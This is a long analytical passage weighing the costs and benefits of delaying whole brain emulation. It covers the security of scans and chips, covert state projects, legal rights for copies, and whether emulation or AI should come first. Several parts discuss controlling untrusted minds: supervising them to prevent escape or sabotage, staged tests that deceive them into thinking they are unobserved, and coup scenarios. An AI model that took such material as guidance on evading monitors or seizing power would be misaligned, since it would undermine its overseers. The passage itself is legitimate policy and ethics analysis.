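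Hanson is sceptical. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he describes the paper as an auxiliary argument for a view he had long disputed, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. He had already given one reason for doubt in a 2008 online debate, when he commented on Shulman's post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* and pointed out that conglomerates usually become more efficient when split into smaller firms. A million copies could share a loyalty and still not know what to make or which of their plans was wrong. This seems a good reason to doubt that superorganisms would run the whole economy. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they could act as a police force, because a police force can be wasteful and still do its job.

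### Why better understanding cuts both ways

A computer can run an emulation that nobody understands. The program can simulate 86 billion neurons using models of individual cells without its owner knowing which circuits make the emulated person loyal or anxious. If brain scanning is ready before neuroscientists understand those circuits, people will be able to run emulations before anyone can explain them.

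Emulations would be harder to look after if their owners did not understand how the brain works. Krzanowski and Krzanowski argue in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* that a program able to replicate all of a brain's functions must also replicate its capacity for mental disorder. So even a perfect copy of a healthy donor could become ill, and waking up without a body seems as likely a trigger as any. An owner who understood the brain might find and correct the parameter or circuit causing the illness. Without that understanding, the owner could restore the last saved copy, but the illness would probably return under the same conditions.

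The same knowledge would let an owner change an emulated person's character. Someone who could locate an excess of fear could also remove a reluctance to harm civilians. With current knowledge, such edits would be crude. Shulman expects that most trial-and-error edits would leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, and that experimenters would delete the failures. Salamon warns that edited brains could "become inhuman fast". If experimenters understood the brain better, they would ruin fewer copies before an edit worked, whether its purpose was good or bad.

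A ruler could also get obedient emulations without editing them. Shulman's ruler selects a loyal donor, tests copies in staged situations, keeps the version that behaves well and resets it before it changes. Salamon compares this to a panopticon, a prison in which the guards can watch every inmate. None of this requires knowing how the brain produces loyalty. A delay that gave neuroscientists more time would therefore add less to a would-be dictator's powers than one might expect, since a willing donor and a backup are nearly as good as editing.

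Understanding emulations well enough to edit them would make a bigger difference to people who had not volunteered. A thief who stole a dissident's scan and could only reset it would still have an uncooperative copy, but precise editing might let him turn the copy into a servant. Bradley and Saad (2025) say in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that AI development should avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration, and they discuss in general terms how these aims conflict. Editing an emulated person to be safe for others would reduce the threat by means that most people would call mistreatment.

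### Using untrustworthy emulations to make trustworthy ones

The first useful emulations may not be faithful copies of anyone. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, suggests that they might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom engineers had gradually altered to perform better. A company or government that waited for stable, humane emulations would risk losing an enormous advantage to a rival that did not, and somebody would be more likely to give in as the wait grew longer.

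He proposes shortening the wait by having the unreliable emulations work on the problem while humans supervise them to prevent escape or sabotage. On fast enough hardware, a trustworthy team of emulations could think a hundred times as fast as people, but supervision would reduce the speedup. If human supervisors had to do 5% of the work at their own pace, the work would take 0.05 + 0.95/100, or about 6%, of the original time, which is a 17-fold speedup. A five-year wait would shrink to less than four months.

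With present chips, the gain would be much smaller, because an emulation can run at most about five times as fast as a person. With the same 5% of human supervision, the overall speedup would be about 4, and the wait would still be more than a year. A later arrival could therefore help in this respect if chips improve enough to run emulations faster as well as in greater numbers, although tissue experiments would still go no faster for anybody.

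Some of the results would also be easier to check than others. If an untrusted emulation proposes a better cell model, scientists can test it against recordings from living neurons. If it reports that the next emulation will be loyal, they have no equally simple test, and a resentful worker would have strong reason to lie. The method therefore seems promising for improving fidelity but much less reliable for establishing trust. The workers might also be suffering people, and the project would have to keep them confined until they had built their replacements.

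### The security argument

The value of an emulation depends on having a computer to run it. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can essentially enforce their property rights in computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal.

1. Emulations can work, fight and plan only while they have chips, so control of chips determines who can run how many.
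2. If owners can keep their chips, a state or company gets more emulations by buying more hardware. That takes years, and rivals can see it happening.
3. If attackers can take over other people's chips, the best attacker can multiply its emulations in a day. Some of the new ones can be hackers, who go on to steal more chips.
4. Every government then has reason to fear a sudden attack and to strike first, before somebody takes its own data centres.

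Criminals already steal computing time. *Hijacking Computers for Cryptocurrency Mining* (2018), a discussion on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, is about programs that use other people's machines to earn digital currency. Mining can be split among thousands of separate computers, but the chips running an emulation have to exchange signals constantly. At human speed, the design described earlier allows 100 microseconds for each update. A message between distant home computers takes about 50 milliseconds, so an emulation spread across hijacked laptops would run at least 500 times too slowly. A thief would have to take over a whole data centre, and its owner would probably notice.

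Stealing an emulation would be easier than stealing the hardware to run it. A finished brain file of two petabytes would take about 18 days to send over a ten-gigabit connection, or under two days over one ten times as fast. An employee could also carry it out on hard drives, a few at a time. Shulman expects the incentive for piracy to be stronger than for any previous software, because emulated labour would make up so much of a business's costs. He thinks a superorganism with stable shared values could protect its profits by limiting its own copying, without relying on the courts. Stolen emulations of ordinary people might refuse to work, but the thief could torture them, or keep restarting them from the saved file and trying different approaches until one worked.

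### Whether delay helps the defenders

Eckersley and Sandberg's argument depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Communications of the ACM's *Technical Perspective*, which introduces research on unintended ways to compute with a processor's timing, observes that exploits appear to be everywhere in software and hardware. An exploit is a technique that reliably makes a system behave in ways its builders did not intend.

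By 2026, AI systems can find serious flaws in widely used programs and build working attacks on them with little human help. They can also help the people who maintain those programs find the flaws and write fixes. Defenders have some natural advantages, since they can search their own code before releasing it, and a program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws. At present, though, attackers benefit from the delay between discovery and repair, because an attack can begin within hours and many organisations take months to install a fix. Developers are also using AI to write new code very quickly, and that code contains flaws too.

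Verified software could change this. Its developers prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, which rules out whole classes of attack. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, but AI is making such proofs much less work to write. An emulation would be a good candidate for verification because the program that updates neurons could be short and seldom change. But a proof about software assumes that the hardware behaves as described, an assumption that timing attacks exploit, and it can't stop a dishonest technician from stealing hard drives.

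Several decades of delay could plausibly give defenders an advantage over intruders, but it is hard to be confident because attackers will have the same time and the same AI. The present imbalance is a poor guide because no human emulation is likely to exist before the late 2040s.

Cheaper chips would make each theft more dangerous. One emulation needs 20,000 chips, which now cost about half a billion dollars, so only someone with the resources of a government or a large company could use a file stolen today. If the price of that computing power halved every two years, it would fall to about $500,000 in twenty years, and an ordinary criminal gang could afford to run a stolen emulation. The machine would also be small enough to hide or steal. To offset this, better security would have to reduce thefts faster than cheaper computing increased the number of people who could profit from them.

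Someone could also steal a stored scan decades before cell models exist and keep it until they do. If an archive has a 1% chance of a breach each year, it has an 18% chance of at least one in twenty years. Dividing the scans among ten independent archives would prevent a monopoly, but if each carried the same risk, the chance of a breach in at least one of them over those twenty years would be 87%. A ban that held back cell models but left scanning legal would lengthen this exposure, and nobody could recall the stolen files.

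### Open or secret research

Eckersley and Sandberg think that making emulation technology open would make it safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They cite some arguments that the computers can be secured, so they tentatively recommend openness.

If computers are secure, publishing the emulation code would let many groups reach a working emulation at about the same time, so none would have a monopoly. Outsiders could also inspect the code for errors and hidden controls, and people without chips or scans could do little harm with it. If computers are insecure, a thief who had the published code would need to steal only a scan and computing time, and could take them from different places.

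Who controls the first emulations depends largely on what researchers publish. Cell models and simulation software describe brains in general, and scientists need to share them for medical reasons anyway, but a human scan is a particular person. Researchers could publish their methods and guard the scans, which would keep most of the benefit of openness if the scans stayed secure. Publishing the last few steps deserves more caution than the 2014 recommendation suggests. Computers may turn out to be less secure than the publishers hoped, and thieves could then use the published steps to turn any stolen scan into a working person.

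Secrecy has the opposite problem, because it tends to leave one group in control. A successful company might also choose it. In the 2008 debate, Shulman argued that a firm with sole knowledge of how to make cost-effective emulations would earn far more from its research spending than anyone else. Patents and copyrights would not protect the technology well, so selling it would mean losing control of it. He also thought it absurd to expect governments to knowingly leave such a firm in private hands, so he assumed it would try to acquire hardware without attracting hostile attention.

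Hanson replied that whoever was ahead in making emulations would not necessarily be ahead in making them cheaper, and that other people with money could invest in research too. The economist James Miller added that a rival could borrow whatever it needed if lenders expected it to make a profit. Shulman answered that lenders would need confidence in contracts and in the government's restraint. A borrower who won might also be too powerful for any court to make it repay. Under ordinary commercial law, Hanson and Miller are probably right, since rival technology companies usually catch up within a few years. But they assume that rivals know what they have to match and are legally allowed to try.

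### Covert and state projects after a ban

A ban on whole brain emulation would stop publicly known companies and universities, and any group that continued would have to carry out the final stage of the research in secret, without patents, ordinary loans or outside reviewers. Governments would be best able to continue, because they can classify a laboratory, order people not to talk about it and protect it from inspectors, as the Soviet government did with its biological weapons programme.

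Governments might take over the field even without a ban. *Billion Dollar Bots*, Miller's post in the 2008 debate, describes a scenario in which a group spends $300 million renting spare computing power. This gives it about $3 billion worth of hardware for the thousand hours it needs to prove that it has made an emulation. The emulation is ten times slower than a person and commercially useless, but everyone can see that computers will get cheaper, so governments start spending trillions on projects like the Manhattan Project. Two rival militaries would each prefer that both slow down and take care, but each is better off rushing, whatever the other does. Hanson objected that Miller was assuming people would behave as if in a total war, and that there need not be a race to win.

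A ban could postpone that race, because it would prevent the public demonstration that starts it. If a covert project succeeded anyway, it would have a head start over rivals who might not know they were behind. Salamon illustrates the value of a head start with the atomic bomb, where the United States led by about four years. With abundant hardware, a project whose emulations ran a thousand times as fast as people could turn a lead of that length into four thousand years of thinking. She counts this as a possible advantage for safety, since the leader would have time to be careful. A leader who wanted to seize power could also use that time to plan. At five times human speed, which present chips allow, the same lead would give twenty years of thinking.

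With today's hardware, a secret emulation project would be a poor way to take over a country. One very large data centre could run fifteen emulations at five times human speed, enough to do the work of 75 people. Any government already has more loyal officials than that. After ten more years of 2.5-fold annual growth, 1% of the world's AI chips could run about 70,000 copies, roughly the size of the regular British army. They would still need drones, money or willing humans to act in the physical world, but they could run the surveillance and administration that a coup needs. None of them would defect, whereas coups often fail because some officers refuse to take part.

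A power grab is therefore easiest when scanning has been banned for a long time, the chip industry is unrestricted and a government breaks the ban late. The project would probably have one donor, chosen for loyalty to the people in charge, and enough computing power to run many copies of that donor before anyone outside found out. A government that broke the ban early could choose the same donor and keep the same secrecy, but it could run very few copies, and other countries might still have time to respond. Even after losing track of the laboratories, inspectors could reduce the danger by watching large data centres for unexplained work, since a secret emulation is of little use for seizing power until somebody runs thousands of copies.

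## What the extra years cost and what they can buy

Chips and stolen brain scans would accumulate during a delay, but legislators and scientists would also have more time to prepare. The strongest argument for a later arrival is that no country is ready for even one emulated person, and that emulations would suffer most from any issues people had neglected to settle.

### Laws for copied people

Most law assumes that each person exists only once. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) surveys the technology's moral problems, and Sandberg described some of the legal ones in an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. Courts would have to decide whether a contract binds every copy of the person who signed it, whether all the copies are married to the same spouse, and whether each is guilty of a crime committed before the copying. If every copy can vote, anyone with enough computers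 can add votes by running more copies. Any rule for property would be awkward. If copies share the original's wealth equally, a donor with $1 million and a thousand copies leaves each of them $1,000, and if they inherit nothing, they start with no money and run on computers that somebody else owns.

Consent is no easier. A scan that destroys the brain, with an unknown chance that the emulation will work, resembles assisted suicide, which most countries prohibit even for the dying. The donor's consent also doesn't guarantee the copies' consent, because any of them may change its mind. Somebody has to decide whether a copy may refuse work that the donor agreed to, and who pays for its computing time if it does.

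Gizmodo proposes a list of rights for emulations, including the rights to privacy, to read one's own source code, to copy oneself, and not to be shut down or edited against one's will. Sandberg raised another, the right to run fast enough to deal with ordinary people. An unlimited right to copy oneself would let an emulation multiply its votes if each copy could vote. A right not to be shut down is worth little unless somebody has a duty to pay for the electricity, which for one emulation drawing 13 megawatts would cost about $9 million a year at eight cents a kilowatt-hour.

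*Sims and Vulnerability*, a 2022 article on the ethics of creating emulated minds, treats their protection as mainly a problem of designing institutions, and favours several competing institutions over one central authority. Being able to move to another host would give an emulation some defence against a cruel one, provided the law made the first host hand over the file and delete its own copy. Parliaments could start this work now, and would need years to do it well. Rights and ownership claims would be hard to take back once millions of copies depended on them.

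### Tests on animals, and failed versions of people

A slower programme would let researchers learn more from emulated animals before they emulated a person. They could train a mouse to run a maze, scan its brain, and check whether the emulated mouse remembers the maze and still behaves like a mouse after a month. A regulator could require a minimum set of such tests before anyone tried to emulate a human brain.

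Sandberg's paper turns the precautions he suggested for virtual mice into a principle of analogy for this work. He also points out that the hope of replacing laboratory animals with emulations is circular, because making an accurate emulation will probably require experiments on living animals first.

The first human emulations could have brain damage because early scans may contain errors. Sandberg thinks their makers would have a duty to look after them and might have no right to switch them off. It is unclear whether they could store a damaged emulation and try again with a better version. Koene (2025) raises the same problem about model selection, the stage at which developers try many versions of an emulation and discard the imperfect ones. This is good practice in ordinary software, but each discarded emulation might be a person.

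Bradley and Saad illustrate this worry with a story set in 2080. A company called OpenMind scans thousands of volunteers and builds an emulation, Emma, from the averages. She starts out incoherent and becomes a functioning mind only after millions of years of simulated experience and constant adjustment. To make sure she is safe, the company tests her by tricking her into thinking she has escaped, and erases her memory when she does the wrong thing. It makes her feel fear whenever she has a forbidden thought, until she stops having it, and deletes copies of her along the way. It then sells her labour, with special editions for armies and totalitarian governments.

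Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this treatment of Emma: wrongful creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting of her abilities, and denial of any political voice. Several are hard to avoid because they are part of the safety testing. For example, a company has to deceive an emulation to learn how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay such systems unless and until they have resolved these problems. They don't think this depends on being sure that Emma is conscious. They consider it reasonable to put the probability that she is at 50% or more, and argue that even at 1% the treatment would need a justification, given how many copies go through the process and for how long.

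They also answer three defences that OpenMind might offer. The first is that Emma's life is good on balance, but pleasure given to a later copy does nothing for an earlier one that the company tormented and deleted. The second is that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. They admit that the ethics of technological races are difficult, but reply that companies would create the race they fear if they all reasoned this way. The third is that civilisation would lose too much by waiting. They reply that people have often excused atrocities against outsiders by pointing to benefits for their own group.

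Much of what happens to Emma results from building a mind by trial and error. A faithful copy of one willing donor would be coherent from the start, and people who knew the donor would have some idea of the copy's values. Its owner might still confine it, watch it and lie to it, but it would not need to go through millions of years of confusion. So the argument is strongest against crude emulations, and is a good reason to wait until the cell models are accurate.

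However, cheaper computing increases the danger. One stage of Emma's testing fits about 10 million years of experience into just under two years. If each emulation ran at five times human speed on 20,000 chips, this would take roughly a million emulations and 20 billion chips, more than a thousand times the world's supply in January 2026. No company could mistreat emulations on that scale today. If the rules didn't improve during a long delay, the delay would only increase the number of possible victims.

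### Whether anyone would prepare during a ban

The rules might well not improve. Bradley and Saad tell a believable fictional story in which decades pass and scientists emulate flies, mice and monkeys, yet most of the public still dismisses the idea that emulations are conscious, and employees with ethical doubts quietly leave the company.

Hanson's *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* sets out three views about public deliberation. Some want to delay emulation so that society has longer to think. Others want visible efforts to start sooner, because they expect nobody to think seriously before then. Still others believe early publicity makes such things go worse, and cite nanotechnology as an example. Hanson weakly estimates that neither delay nor early publicity would help much.

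Some evidence supports the second view. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise about digital minds, meaning any computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent put the chance of creating one at 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Yet Caviola and Saad knew of no government or international body with a plan for it. If a 20% chance within five years hasn't led governments to plan, a ban that moved the date to 2070 seems unlikely to.

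Caviola and Saad also asked respondents whether a moratorium on digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad. Opinion was mixed but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters cited time to prepare and indirect benefits for AI safety, while opponents feared that safety measures would come later and that the first digital minds would appear when more was at stake. The survey is only a rough guide to emulation, since most respondents expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already consider the subject important.

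Sandberg told Live Science that society needs to look ahead before the technology is perfected. According to *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary from the publisher of his paper, he sees a pressing need for modellers to guard against software suffering as the field progresses. But he doubts that reasoning alone can establish whether software suffers. "We have to build these systems," he says, because he thinks philosophers will start to get relevant information only when they can ask a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain.

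The emulation's answer would be weaker evidence than he suggests. A faithful copy of someone who believes they are conscious will say it is conscious, because it behaves as the original would. A respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, similarly pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving as an emulation would, by definition, still express enthusiasm. Complaints of pain would be a good reason to stop an experiment, but an emulation's testimony might never settle whether it is conscious. Twenty years of waiting wouldn't settle it either, so lawmakers will probably have to protect emulations without knowing.

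How much preparation gets done therefore depends on how governments delay emulation. They could slow a visible programme, for example by licensing human emulation only after mouse emulations had passed their tests for ten years. Laboratories would stay open, inspectors would gain experience, and courts would hear early cases about who owns scans. Under an outright ban, most specialists would find other work, and fidelity tests would stop if the ban covered animals. Legislators would also have little reason to draft a code of rights for emulated people after outlawing them. A ban can include funding for research into the subject it restricts, as Metzinger's moratorium was meant to, but someone would have to keep funding that research while the technology remained banned.

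A slowed programme has its own weakness, because each published result brings human emulation closer. A government that had promised ten more years of tests on mouse emulations would be under great pressure to shorten that period once the emulations worked.

Bradley and Saad would like a global moratorium on emulations and on AI systems more advanced than today's until there is an adequate plan. They call this option fleeting and perhaps unrealistic, and tentatively suggest four others. Governments could prohibit particular designs, pay for research on consciousness and safety, give legal protection to systems that may deserve it, or tax mistreatment. To set the tax, they would multiply a score for the system's signs of moral status by a score for how badly its owner would be treating it if it had that status. A faithful human emulation would be near the maximum on the first score, so its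 owner could lower the tax only by treating it better. All four options would work better with a visible programme, because officials can't tax or inspect a laboratory they don't know about.

### The risk of waiting against the risk of arriving

Taking more time to prepare is risky because civilisation might not last until the preparations are complete. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk to ask when superintelligent AI should arrive. Gan's model of pauses relies on the same distinction. For emulation, the state risk comes from dangers such as nuclear war that persist during the wait, and the step risk comes from the arrival of emulations.

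Let r be the yearly state risk, and s(D) the step risk if emulation arrives D years later than it otherwise would. The chance of avoiding catastrophe both while waiting and on arrival is then exp(−rD) × (1 − s(D)). Suppose, for illustration, that r is 0.1%, which adds up to nearly 10% over a century, and that the step risk without delay is 10%, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90%. The state risk during a twenty-year delay multiplies that chance by 0.98, so the delay helps only if preparation brings the step risk below about 8.2%.

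The table gives the break-even step risk for other invented values, always starting from 10%.

| Yearly state risk | 10-year delay | 20-year delay | 50-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.9% | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 8.2% | 5.4% |
| 0.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% | Impossible, even at zero |

Another year of delay is worthwhile only while the step risk is falling by more than r × (1 − s), or 0.09 percentage points a year at the start of the example. Suppose that a slowed but visible programme removed 3% of the remaining step risk each year. After twenty years the step risk would be 5.5%, and the chance of coming through would rise to 92.6%. If prohibition removed only 0.5% a year because most of the specialists had left, the step risk would still be 9.0% after twenty years and the chance of coming through would be 89.2%, slightly lower than with no delay. Even under the visible programme,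 further delay would add more risk than it removed after about 38 years.

Preparation lowers the step risk, but a growing computing overhang raises it. If the overhang raised the risk by 3% a year, that would cancel everything the visible programme achieved. Eckersley and Sandberg prefer an early arrival, which amounts to guessing that the overhang raises the risk faster than preparation lowers it.

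Nobody has measured r or s. McAleese quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that all natural disasters together carry about a 1 in 10,000 risk of existential catastrophe per century, or one in a million a year. Nearly all of r therefore comes from human activity, including war, engineered diseases and AI. If natural disasters were the only dangers, almost any improvement in safety would justify waiting. To estimate the benefit of waiting, McAleese guesses that each year of safety research lowers the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, from a starting level of 50%. Assuming the same rate for emulation would be optimistic, because the field has fewer than 500 people and most of them are trying to build emulations.

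Bostrom judges state risk to be low compared with the step risk from AI. In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei questions this by citing the Great Filter, which is whatever explains why we see no other civilisations in space. If most civilisations destroy themselves at about our stage, r is higher than it looks. Hanson uses the same idea, but notes that it raises only the risks that would leave the universe empty. These include a collapse during the arrival of emulations, but not a tyranny of emulations, which could still spread to other stars. The evidence is weak, because life may be rare for reasons that lie billions of years in our past.

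The formula also assumes that state risk ends when the transition succeeds. McAleese can defend this for a superintelligence that shares human values, since it might be powerful enough to prevent every other catastrophe, but a few thousand emulated people could not prevent them all. If emulation reduced the yearly risk from r to q, each year of delay would add a risk of only r − q. In the example, if emulation halved the yearly risk, the break-even step risk for a twenty-year delay would rise from 8.2% to 9.1%. If emulation made no difference to the other dangers, any reduction in step risk would justify the delay.

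Hanson expects emulation to make a large difference, because richer and more capable civilisations are harder to destroy and emulations would make ours richer sooner. This and the overhang are his two strongest reasons for speed. But if emulated workers cost far more than living ones at first, they will add little wealth early on, and delaying them will reduce safety only slightly.

### Answers that depend on values

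The formula counts only the survival of civilisation. For individuals, the main harm from delay may be dying before anyone can emulate them. About 60 million people die each year, but at billions of dollars a scan, hardly any of them could have been emulated in the first years. A twenty-year delay therefore mostly harms people who die in the last twenty years before emulation becomes affordable. If it never becomes affordable, the delay harms very few people in this way.

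A person who could afford emulation, and who cared only about their own survival, should replace the state risk with their own chance of dying. Anyone with more than a 10% chance of dying in the next twenty years, which includes nearly everyone over sixty, would lose from the delay in the example even if it eliminated the step risk. *Superintelligence 27* similarly argues that a person-affecting view, which gives weight only to people who exist now or will exist anyway, favours faster AI development because advanced technology might save them.

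This argument fails if the copy is somebody else. Hanson notes that people who think uploading kills should perhaps want delay. Cheap, reliable brain preservation would also weaken the argument, because people who died during the delay could be preserved until emulation arrived. The biostasis survey asked practitioners whether emulation could count as revival, and many mostly or fully expected that it could, though people in that field might be expected to think so. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* adds that believing this makes the security problem more personal, because the mind running on a stranger's computer would be your own. People who hope to be emulated therefore have reason to want good laws first, as well as reason to hurry.

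People also disagree about whether a world of emulations would be good. Hanson expects competition to produce vast numbers of them working for subsistence wages, just enough to pay for the computers they run on. He is confident that their lives would be worth living and counts their numbers as a reason to hurry. Others consider such a world an abomination and would delay or prevent it. Caviola and Saad found no consensus on whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall, though opinion leaned slightly positive.

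A temporary delay mostly removes the early years, when chips are scarce and emulations few, so admirers of Hanson's world lose little and its opponents spare few people from poverty. One of Hanson's readers made a related objection, that the whole era of humanlike emulations might last a few years out of trillions and so would hardly matter to somebody adding up all future welfare. If the future lasts a million years, twenty years are 0.002% of it, and even a tiny improvement in the odds of survival outweighs their loss. People who object to emulations living in poverty should care most about what happens during the delay, because they need a minimum wage or a limit on copying to be in force before emulations become numerous. Hanson adds that some people hope the world will soon organise to restrain competition, and would prefer emulations to come after that.

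Moral views about copies also affect whether delay is worthwhile. *Replication Ethics* examines how much ethical weight many emulations of one brain should carry, and compares this with the value people place on diversity among other species. If a million copies of one donor matter less than a million different people, there is less reason to hurry towards a world that begins with a single scan. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that emulations might have a different moral status from ours. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, so if a living brain depends on such states, nobody could duplicate or restore it, whereas a deleted program can be restored from a backup. On this view, routine deletion would be a much smaller wrong than Bradley and Saad suppose, and there would be less reason to wait for laws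 against it. However, the physical premise is speculative, and restoring a copy from a backup would not undo any suffering it experienced before its owner deleted it.

Finally, emulations can't catch diseases. Hanson thinks they would survive a biological disaster especially well, so anyone who fears engineered plagues has a reason to want them early. The first ones would still need living people to run power stations and replace broken chips, so the advantage would begin only when robots could do that work. Emulations might also be easier to kill in other ways. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that if they all lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson's book *The Age of Em* proposes, a few large bombs could destroy the entire population. Fear of plague therefore favours an earlier date more than fear of nuclear war does. Someone who thinks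 only the survival of biological humans counts would see no benefit in emulations outliving everybody else.

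## Whether advanced AI comes first

Whether AGI or emulation arrives first affects both how long a ban on emulation could last and how dangerous emulation would be when it came. If AGI arrived first, it could do in months the research that the ban had held back for decades, or it could help inspectors enforce the ban permanently. If emulations arrived first, some of them would probably work on building AGI.

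### One transition or two

Bostrom points out that AI would still be dangerous if emulation came first. The world would go through one upheaval when emulations arrived and another when somebody, quite possibly an emulation, built an AI far more intelligent than any of them. According to Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 27*, he thinks the first upheaval would probably be less risky with emulation than with AI, but he is unsure whether the total risk would be lower once the second upheaval is included.

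He expects people to handle AI better if emulations already exist. Emulations would be numerous and fast, so a new AI would outpace them less than it would outpace us. The AI would probably be easier to control if its overseers were closer to it in ability. The group that led in emulation would also have a longer lead over its rivals, and could build AI without rushing.

Bostrom doubts two of the usual reasons for thinking emulations would be safer than AI. The first is that people know how human minds behave. He objects that they know much less about how an edited mind would behave, and that engineers can design an AI to be understood. The second is that emulations would start with human values. He objects that a copy might be accurate enough to do paid work but not to preserve the original's conscience, and that people are often not very kind anyway.

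Developing emulation first is safer if it reduces the risk from AI by enough to outweigh its own risk. Let a be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in a world without emulations, b the same chance in a world that already has them, and e the step risk of emulation itself. The condition is met when (1 − e) × (1 − b) is greater than 1 − a. The table gives the value b must fall below for some invented values of a and e.

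| Risk from AI without emulations | If emulation's step risk is 5% | If emulation's step risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Cannot fall far enough | Cannot fall far enough |
| 20% | 15.8% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 44.4% |

Someone who expects people to manage AI well has little to gain from emulation, whereas a pessimist needs only a small improvement to justify it. Bostrom likewise thinks promoting emulation makes more sense for people who are pessimistic about controlling AI, and for those who worry less about brain-inspired AI, a later AI transition, or a world divided among many powers. He thinks the case is also stronger if the two technologies are due at about the same time, presumably because a modest push could then change which arrives first.

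### Emulated people as overseers of AI

Salamon is more hopeful, and thinks that passing through a period with emulations would probably improve the odds of a good outcome. In her talk on joint work with Shulman, she describes today's world as unstable and likely to end in one of four lasting conditions: totalitarianism, human extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion (in which AI rapidly improves itself), or an uncontrolled one. A world with emulations would also be unstable, because emulated researchers could design AGI faster than living ones.

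Her main reason is that emulations are familiar. People could work out safety measures for humanlike minds before the technology existed, which is harder to do for an AI nobody has seen. Emulations might also be more cautious, since they could expect to live indefinitely and would already have been through one radical technological change.

She also cites a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The point is that better computers keep making AI research more powerful, while the people supervising it think no faster. Emulations would speed up with the computers, so they could keep better track of the AI they were experimenting with. Hanson has similarly argued that fast and numerous emulations would oversee AI better than living people.

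Emulated overseers would be few compared with the AI, however. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI. Faster chips would speed up the AI as well as its overseers. Damon Binder, who studies existential risks at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, very probably wrote the memo. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, lists it under the username djbinder, and the career djbinder describes on the EA Forum matches the one in AI Frontiers' *Damon Binder*.

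Binder also doubts that an emulation would be a good starting point for a safe superintelligence. Small chemical changes to a brain can alter someone's personality, and making a person much more intelligent would be a far larger change. He thinks the effects would probably be harder to interpret than those of changing an AI whose design the engineers controlled. He sees little need to study an emulation to learn about human values, because researchers can interview living people, and language models have already learned a great deal about morality from human writing.

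Salamon is least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first. She thinks the supply of computer hardware is hard to influence, while more money might help with brain imaging and especially with computational neuroscience. But progress in all three would also speed up brain-like AI, and she leaves open which technology would gain more.

### The danger of stopping partway

Benson-Tilsen thinks AI would gain more from emulation research, and this is his main argument against it. He agrees that a true human emulation would be very valuable, because it could make itself more intelligent and then stop anyone from building a dangerous AGI. But scientists would have to create partial brain emulations first, and even one as limited as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron might show AI developers a better way for their systems to learn. He argues that solving anywhere from 5% to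 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and that a research programme is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

Benson-Tilsen argues that knowledge of the brain will arrive piece by piece, because some features are easy to measure and others extremely hard. Researchers will be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning, by training the missing parts until the whole model performs well. But it is easier to train a model to be useful than to make it human, so the result would become more capable and less like a person. AI companies could also take the same unfinished model and train it further. He imagines a copy that is accurate for about thirty seconds and then drifts away from the original because its learning rules are not human ones.

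He considers two ways around the problem and rejects both. One is to keep the project secret until it succeeds, but a project that large would take many years and would probably leak. The other is to copy a brain without trying to understand it, but he points out that anyone with the tools to do this could use them earlier to copy a piece of cortex, which AI developers could train.

One reader objected that AI companies are improving their systems quickly without help from neuroscience, so leaks would hardly matter. Benson-Tilsen answered that people who want emulations to protect the world from AI are assuming that human brains can do something important that AI cannot. If they are right, a project close to success has already put that ability into a computer. This is a good reply to people who want emulation for AI safety. It has less force against people who want to survive death, because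 their reason does not depend on brains being better than AI.

His case is stronger the more likely the emulation project is to be finished. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. A successful emulation project adds a 5% risk of its own but halves the risk from AI, while a project that stalls raises the risk from AI to 60%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 50% without the project, 71% if it succeeds and 40% if it stalls. Starting the project makes people safer only if it has at least a 32% chance of finishing. That threshold would be high for any project this difficult.

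Binder estimates that the harm would be far smaller. He lists 20 major advances behind modern AI and judges that neuroscience strongly influenced only two: the original idea of an artificial neural network, in 1958, and a design for processing images, in 1989. It weakly influenced five others. He guesses that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of current progress in AI, and that $100 million for emulation research would equal about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these percentages gives 0.2% of a year, so the money would bring AGI forward by less than a day.

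Benson-Tilsen's claim could still be true. He accepts that AI has gained little from neuroscience so far, but attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress. Binder's average is therefore weak evidence of how much a nearly complete emulation programme would contribute to AI research. Binder also considers a 20% chance per decade that AI research gets stuck and neuroscience supplies an idea that saves five years, which gives neuroscience as a whole an expected gain of one year per decade. A small grant would account for a few days of that gain, but a programme large enough to make the discovery itself could account for most of it. The disagreement therefore matters mainly for large, successful programmes.

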